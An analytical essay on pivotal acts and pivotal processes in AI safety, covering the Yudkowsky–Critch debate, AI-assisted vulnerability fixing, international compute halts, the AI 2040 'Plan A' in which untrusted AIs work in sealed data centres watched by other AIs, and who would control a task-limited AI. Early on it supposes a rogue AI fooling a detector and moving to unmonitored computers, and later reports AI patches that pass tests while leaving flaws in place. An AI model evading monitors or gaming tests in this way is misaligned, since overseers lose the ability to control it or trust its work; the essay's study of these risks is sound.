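Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch leaves the details vague. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the GPU example to be frank that such plans are scary. Another reader suggested that perhaps nobody can name a route to a pivotal outcome that avoids politically unthinkable steps.

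Another reader thought the emitters would probably need explosives, so putting one beside a data centre would be much like aiming a missile at it. A false alarm would set off the emitter, possibly in a country that had never agreed to the scheme.

They also disagreed about whether a rogue AI could hack the system. The same reader described devices that are, in practice, impossible to hack. They run a fixed program, take very few inputs and compare the results of three separate computers. A sceptic answered that a detector of rogue AI couldn't be that simple, because it would have to process large amounts of data from untrusted machines and receive regular updates. An AI that fooled the detector could leave the emitters alone until it had moved to computers outside their range.

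Yudkowsky's reply is strong against this example but weaker against the idea of sharing the work. Any scheme that covers the whole world must deal with those who refuse to join, whether one institution runs it or fifty do. Having fifty gives more people a chance to stop a mistaken attack, but also to block a necessary one, and a fast-moving AI might not leave them time to argue.

### Gradual pressure and defense systems

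The commenter who wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" goes further than Critch and doubts that success needs any decisive moment. Developers may increasingly want aligned AI for ordinary reasons, because a system that does what its users intend is a better product and alignment theory helps engineers build it. Profit, professional culture and useful mathematics could all encourage alignment work. The world might then gradually become safer without anyone noticing an important event at the time. The commenter doesn't claim that commercial pressure would be enough by itself.

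A defender of pivotal acts replied that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major, deliberate actions. The defender also argued that AI is too different from other technologies for their history to be much of a guide. Both sides may be partly right, because customers will pay for an AI that follows instructions, but few will pay to prevent a disaster at another company's laboratory.

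Another alignment researcher prefers the term "AI defense system". It leaves open whether a laboratory, an alliance or a treaty organisation would run the system, which avoids some of the political dispute over pivotal acts. The technical problem is no easier, because somebody still has to build an aligned AI capable enough to defend the world against unaligned ones. The researcher also doubts that people could divide the design of such a system into small steps and check each one separately, like the lines of a proof. To judge a long informal argument, readers often have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, which they can't do from one small piece.

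### Software security as a test

Critch's immune system begins with a much more secure internet. Limited AIs are well suited to this part because the work divides into thousands of bounded tasks, and few people object to having their software repaired.

AIs can now prove that some software is safe in particular respects. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs share. People can rely on these proofs without trusting the AI, as they could with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would prefer AI-written code with a proof of correctness to code written by hand. But 123 libraries are a tiny part of the internet's software.

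Finding flaws in existing code is faster, but somebody then has to repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models to find and fix vulnerabilities. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck sorted the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained. The ledger marked 217 of these as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had not yet reported the remaining 193.

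In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counts 11,813 new findings but only 15 more fixes between 8 September and 2 November.

These figures understate the repairs. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws on its dashboard, because it includes patches that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair flaws in their own products, which never appear in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Still, the 629 patched flaws are only about 12% of the 5,087 Anthropic had reported.

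There are too few people to check, report and patch flaws. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* already named this as the bottleneck in May. By October the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves part of the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. According to Poireault, he had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were confirmed but minor.

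AIs could write the patches too, but so far they do it unreliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom blocked every route of attack without breaking something else. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers concluded that highly automated patching was more likely to add flaws, hide them or change how a program behaves than to fix known flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

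Large companies can keep up better. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing its products several times faster than before.

Limited AIs can therefore do a lot of useful defensive work, but the whole effort can go only as fast as people accept that work. The delay is a serious weakness in a pivotal process, because an attacker can target any program that is still unrepaired. A volunteer's unpatched library can expose a well-staffed company that uses it.

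### A halt by agreement

If defenders can't keep pace with more capable AI, governments could try to stop AI from becoming more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two others, all at MIRI, proposes a halt that could last for decades. Yudkowsky now says that humanity should back off from powerful AI and enhance human intelligence first. One long-time defender of pivotal acts has also come to prefer international bans.

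The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times that.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would need neither.

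Inspectors could enforce these limits only if they knew where the chips were. Countries would therefore track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The agreement would also ban some research. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years, and would fall under the limit. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work they want to ban.

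If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the country's projects by other means. This is more specific than Critch's immune system, but it only partly answers Yudkowsky's question about force.

AI has almost no role in bringing about the halt. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues don't expect AI-assisted defence to be enough by itself. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always favour the attacker. Even where defenders could eventually win, AIs may be able to attack critical systems before anyone has secured them all. The backlog of unfixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger is consistent with this worry.

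They also distrust plans to have AIs solve alignment quickly. Early AIs may not be good enough at the work, and more capable ones are more likely to be dangerous. Developers would have to trust or control those more capable AIs before they had solved alignment.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives AI a much larger part. The group calls its recommendation "Plan A". In the scenario, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and people use the extra decade to make it safe.

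*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country declares its computing hardware and the whole world stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under strict transparency. Companies have to publish their algorithms, but not their trained models.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the controls in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both governments move their chips into data centres that the other side may inspect. The planners estimate that this would cover at least 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The two countries then raise a shared limit on AI ability, and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

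At that point, enormous numbers of AIs work on alignment. The plan doesn't depend on their being trustworthy. They work in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Governments give AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons only once they are very sure the AIs are aligned.

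Some of the jobs in the plan would suit a more limited AI. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists AI auditing that protects privacy among the technologies worth speeding up. Such an auditor might inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival had broken the rules. Its output would be nearly as small as that of an oracle that only proves theorems, but it could let states that don't trust each other reach an agreement.

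The main disagreement about Plan A and the halt is over which danger is greater. MIRI's researchers think it is too risky to build expert-level AIs and rely on them for alignment. The AI Futures Project worries more that a complete stop would collapse before anyone had solved alignment.

Supporters of Plan A don't think it is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the planners gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% if they use a crude slowdown that only caps computing power, and 20% if there is no slowdown. These figures are personal guesses, and the 15% and 95% estimates are compatible only if governments that adopt the plan often carry it out badly. If the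 guess for a crude slowdown is roughly right, much of the plan's benefit depends on many governments administering it well at the same time.

### How governments and laboratories have responded

Neither agreement was in force by December 2026, and laboratories were still releasing more capable models. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with less demanding measures such as greater transparency. When Plan A came out, Axios' *First look* described a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and a Trump administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners put the chance of governments adopting Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%.

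The planners expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose power under the deal. These companies have contributed more readily to shared defence. Anthropic can search for flaws in other people's software and still train its next model, but a halt would stop that training.

One reader of the announcement thinks the planners have overlooked a more likely response, in which a government that believes superintelligence is near and extremely dangerous takes over the AI companies. The reader thinks a takeover would be easier to explain to voters than a complicated deal with China. If the reader is right, fear of AI could concentrate control in a single state, which is close to what Critch wanted to avoid.

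### Total impact and each party's share

Sharing the work doesn't make the total change smaller. The halt would affect everyone who owns many advanced chips or does frontier AI research. Plan A would also transform daily life, even with its restrictions. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives limits for the United States in 2032 of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs under the plan. This impact is enormous compared with today's world, but much of the change comes from AI itself and would arrive sooner in an unrestrained race.

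Each party's share is harder to measure, because the contributions don't add up in a simple way. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Only a worldwide agreement could hold for longer. A country's signature therefore matters little when few others have signed, but a great deal when it is the last one needed. Likewise, the impact of an AI that audits one data centre depends on the rest of the system, as in the example of the two AIs aiming the laser at the asteroid.

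Spreading the change across many parties makes mistakes easier to catch. States can try inspections at a few sites before they extend them, and any participant can object. Plan A is also meant to keep progress reversible. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so each country's data centres would be exposed to the other's forces. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let its rival seize them. A pivotal act that had to surprise every rival could not include safeguards like these.

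These advantages belong mostly to the members. A country that refuses to join would probably see a coalition of the United States and China that is ready to disrupt its laboratories as much like a single actor imposing its will. Critch's distinction between a process and an act is clearest when everyone affected has agreed, and becomes less clear as the coalition relies more on force.

For low-impact AI, how the work is divided between people and machines matters more than how many institutions take part. Under MIRI's halt, governments take nearly all the decisive actions, so an AI that checks code or inspects records can keep to a small, bounded task. Under Plan A, vast numbers of expert-level AIs do the research that the rest of the plan depends on. Inspectors may be able to confine each AI, but together the AIs would have at least as much power as the single AI that Critch did not want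 anyone to use.

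## How long must the protection last, and who would control it?

Whether a single AI or a group of governments stops the rivals, somebody has to keep them from starting again. This is awkward for a task-limited AI because its task has to end, while people will still know how to build a dangerous AI and factories will still be able to make new chips. The longer the protection has to last, the more it matters who controls it.

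### One intervention or continuing enforcement

In a 2021 discussion, somebody suggested bombing every semiconductor factory on Earth. A defender of pivotal acts replied that this wouldn't qualify as one, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let old server farms run AGI. Machines that melted the GPU farms and also stopped anyone from networking new GPUs would qualify, because they would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the ban.

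But stopping new systems is an open-ended task, and developers would adapt. Chip designers, for example, could study which features the machines look for and design chips without them. The defender replied that anyone with such machines could take further action. That is probably true, but each further action would be another large task for the AI.

The AI's order could take several forms:

| The AI's order | When its task ends | How long the protection lasts | Who holds the power afterwards |
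|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the rivals' hardware once | After the strike | Until rivals rebuild or need less hardware | Whoever can order another strike |
| Keep stopping new projects | Never, or on a set date | As long as the AI keeps working | Whoever can command the AI or switch it off |
| Build a means of stopping projects and hand it over | On delivery | As long as its holders can maintain it | The holders |

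Handing over a finished tool fits a task-limited AI best, but it leaves people with the open-ended job of maintaining the protection. The protection might have to last a long time. Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's planners, told Axios that developing superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, and MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades.

### How soon would a cut in computing power wear off?

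Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have, so a single strike on hardware loses its effect even if nobody rebuilds anything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They used results from 38 benchmarks to give 179 models a single capability score, C, and related it to training:

C = k ln F + b

F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is how much extra computation raises the score, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, based on three families of Llama models, is about 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Multiplying F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, would raise the score as much as one year's rise in b, so the computation needed for a given score falls to about a sixth each year.

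Suppose a pivotal act leaves developers with a thousandth of their computing power. The best score they could reach falls by 0.168 × ln 1000, or about 1.16. This is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4, at 1.60, and GPT-5, at 2.65. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, they make up the loss in:

ln 1000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years

This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that it is the same for small and large training runs, and that nobody makes new chips. Above all, it assumes that research continues at full speed with a thousandth of the computing power. It also estimates only the time needed to return to the old level of ability. Reaching a more dangerous level would take longer. However, a developer who had saved a copy of a trained model would not need to train it again.

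The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending mostly on k. At fiftyfold a year, algorithmic progress would offset the cut in 1.8 years. The title of a forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives an even higher figure for developers who are catching up. A critic objected that this estimate relies on models whose makers used a lot of computing power to compensate for inefficient methods, which makes later improvements look larger.

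Recent evidence from inside Anthropic supports a fast rate of algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. Some of these models advanced the frontier. MIRI's halt would set its limit at 10²⁴, a hundred times lower. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would close that gap in about 2.6 years.

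In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another participant concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause could not last as long. A third noted that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, and that dangerous abilities may need more computation.

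An enforcer would also have to keep changing what it measures. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. But according to Faisal, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, though they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. A limit on loss would have treated all three alike. Kaplan would instead track capability scores, whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

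### Research would slow down too

Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so destroying their chips would also slow the improvement that makes up for the loss. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

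With the same researchers and a thousandth of the computing power, progress would be about 22 times slower (1000^0.45). Better algorithms would then take about 86 years to offset the cut, instead of 3.9. This is a long extrapolation, since nobody has tested the formula on a cut nearly that large. The result also changes greatly if factories reopen. The last row below is a hypothetical example in which the stock of chips doubles every year and research speeds up as the stock grows.

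| Assumption | Time to offset a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|
| Sixfold improvement a year, unaffected by the cut | 3.9 years |
| Fiftyfold improvement a year, unaffected by the cut | 1.8 years |
| Sixfold a year before the cut, then 22 times slower | 86 years |
| The same initial slowdown, with chips doubling every year | 7 years |

A one-off strike could therefore buy decades, but only if somebody kept the factories closed, and that is continuing enforcement again.

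Developers who lost their chips and had to use smaller training runs would also lose part of their past progress, which could add to the delay. This is because some algorithms help much more in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a common design called a mixture of experts might make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰.

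AI's own contribution to research could have the opposite effect. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic is already making progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The evaluator METR attributed 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. But the AIs doing research also run on chips, so a strike on hardware would remove much of this acceleration along with the experiments.

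### Does an act that buys little time count as pivotal?

Even a perfect and permanent shutdown of rivals might not give its operators long to think. *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, a forum post about what it calls "internal time pressure", argues this from deliberately generous assumptions. In its main scenario, a limited AI runs scanned copies of a group of enhanced humans, removes every outside threat, keeps the copies calm and sane, and gives them unlimited time. A majority of the copies can vote to launch a sovereign AI or to take away members' votes.

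The newest members then discover that their enhancement has changed their values. If the others notice, they may vote to exclude the newest members, who therefore have a reason to launch a sovereign AI quickly, before anyone has properly checked its goal. The newest members are also the most capable people in the group and may be persuasive enough to succeed.

People can have a reason to hurry even without hidden changes of values. In another example from the post, launching a sovereign AI takes two-thirds of the vote in a referendum. Suppose a plan has 70% support and loses one percentage point a year. Its supporters can win for only a little over three years, so they might accept the risk of a hidden flaw rather than wait. Such flaws can go unnoticed for years. One well-known proposal for combining everybody's wishes had been around that long before it turned out to give extra influence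 to people who want to hurt others.

The operators could reduce this pressure by ordering the limited AI to block every sovereign AI for fifty years, regardless of any vote. At first, factions would gain nothing by hurrying, but the pressure would return as the end of the ban approached. The AI would also have to enforce the ban against its own users, which would make it much less like a tool that follows their orders.

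According to the post's original title, a pivotal act AI might not buy much time. A critic objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another reader answered that the fifty fast researchers count as pivotal under Arbital's definition, even though they might fail. The critic agreed, but the post's author changed the title anyway, because the shutdown in the scenario might do more harm than good if it led to a badly chosen sovereign AI.

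How long the protection must last depends on what the time is for. In the discussion about bombing factories, the defender said that a world whose factories were destroyed ten years earlier would be different but not obviously better. A participant replied that those ten years would be pivotal if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, since researchers would have 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. Which of them is right depends on whether researchers use the years well, so it may become clear only afterwards whether an act was pivotal.

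In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that, starting in January 2027, AI companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking their records. They roughly estimate that this would delay explosive growth in AI abilities by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The cap alone would not be pivotal under the stricter reading, and Larsen and Dean don't claim that it would be.

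### Temptation lasts as long as the tool

Arbital warns that a task-limited AI exposes its users to temptation for as long as they use it. The makers of a sovereign AI face temptation mainly while they are building it, when they may not yet have special power over anyone. If the protection must be continually enforced, the users of a task-limited AI are exposed for longer. As an invented example, suppose one person controls the means of stopping AI projects and has a 1% chance each year of seriously misusing it. The chance of misuse is about 4% over four years and about 40% over fifty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

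If two people had to agree, and their lapses were independent, the fifty-year figure would fall to about 0.5%. But real partners would probably share the same interests and fears, which would make their lapses less independent. Either partner could also block a justified use.

Even well-meaning people could misuse powerful AI. The AI researcher Wei Dai has suggested several ways it could undermine their judgment. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. Even while trying to help, it could also offer them options they find irresistible, or produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

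Wei Dai's comparison of possible success stories for AI safety included the "pivotal tool", a task-limited AI whose users perform a pivotal act with it. Readers discussed how far this approach depends on "human safety", meaning that the users' own values and judgment stay sound. One participant pictured highly competent, careful users whose pivotal act would prevent the problems Wei Dai listed. Another replied that such users would make failure less likely, but the approach would rely on human safety just as much. The reply seems right, because a pivotal tool leaves the long-range decisions to people by design.

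### A small change in daily life and a large one in power

The first participant offered a sample order for the AI to provide the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects "for the foreseeable future", while "minimizing disruption to the current world order" and interpreting everything as the user intends.

The order is for the ability to cause a shutdown rather than for the shutdown itself, so the AI could finish quickly, perhaps by delivering a device that can disable any data centre. The user could then keep the device for decades. The order doesn't specify who would inherit it or what should happen if the user changed.

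Someone must also decide which projects are unsafe. If the user decides, the same device can stop a reckless laboratory, a careful competitor or a project that a political opponent relies on. If the AI decides, it exercises the kind of judgment its designers hoped to avoid giving it. Asking the AI to follow the user's intentions helps with careless wording, but it doesn't protect anyone from a user with bad intentions.

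The limit on disruption could make oversight harder. An open threat would alarm governments and markets, so the least disruptive device might be a secret one that nobody outside the project can inspect or challenge. On the day it was delivered, no computer would stop, no price would change and no one would lose a job. A penalty on visible changes would therefore record almost nothing, even though every AI developer in the world could now work only as long as one person permitted it.

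A penalty based on the AI's own abilities might also miss this if the AI hands over the device and keeps no access to it. A penalty based on people's abilities would catch it, but only by penalizing what the order asked for.

The power might also extend well beyond AI. Yudkowsky remarked that if an AI could release machines that safely found and melted every GPU farm on Earth, using them to melt other things, or threatening to, would probably not be much harder. A user who had promised to stop only dangerous AI projects could break that promise without a much more capable AI.

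One questioner expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as it acted, and doubted that a small country such as Singapore could protect the team from larger governments. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know how to solve this political problem, though he thought it looked much less impossible than alignment. He also counted keeping things stable afterwards as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act.

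Refusing to create such a controller is also dangerous. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if nobody performs a pivotal act, AIs that obey human orders will spread to many owners, any of whom could attack, and the first to do so will probably win.

A better order would name several controllers from different countries, define an unsafe project in advance, make every use public and set an expiry date. Each condition would make abuse harder, but publicity and shared control would also give opponents more chances to resist or block a justified shutdown. An expiry date would end the controllers' power even if nobody had solved alignment by then.
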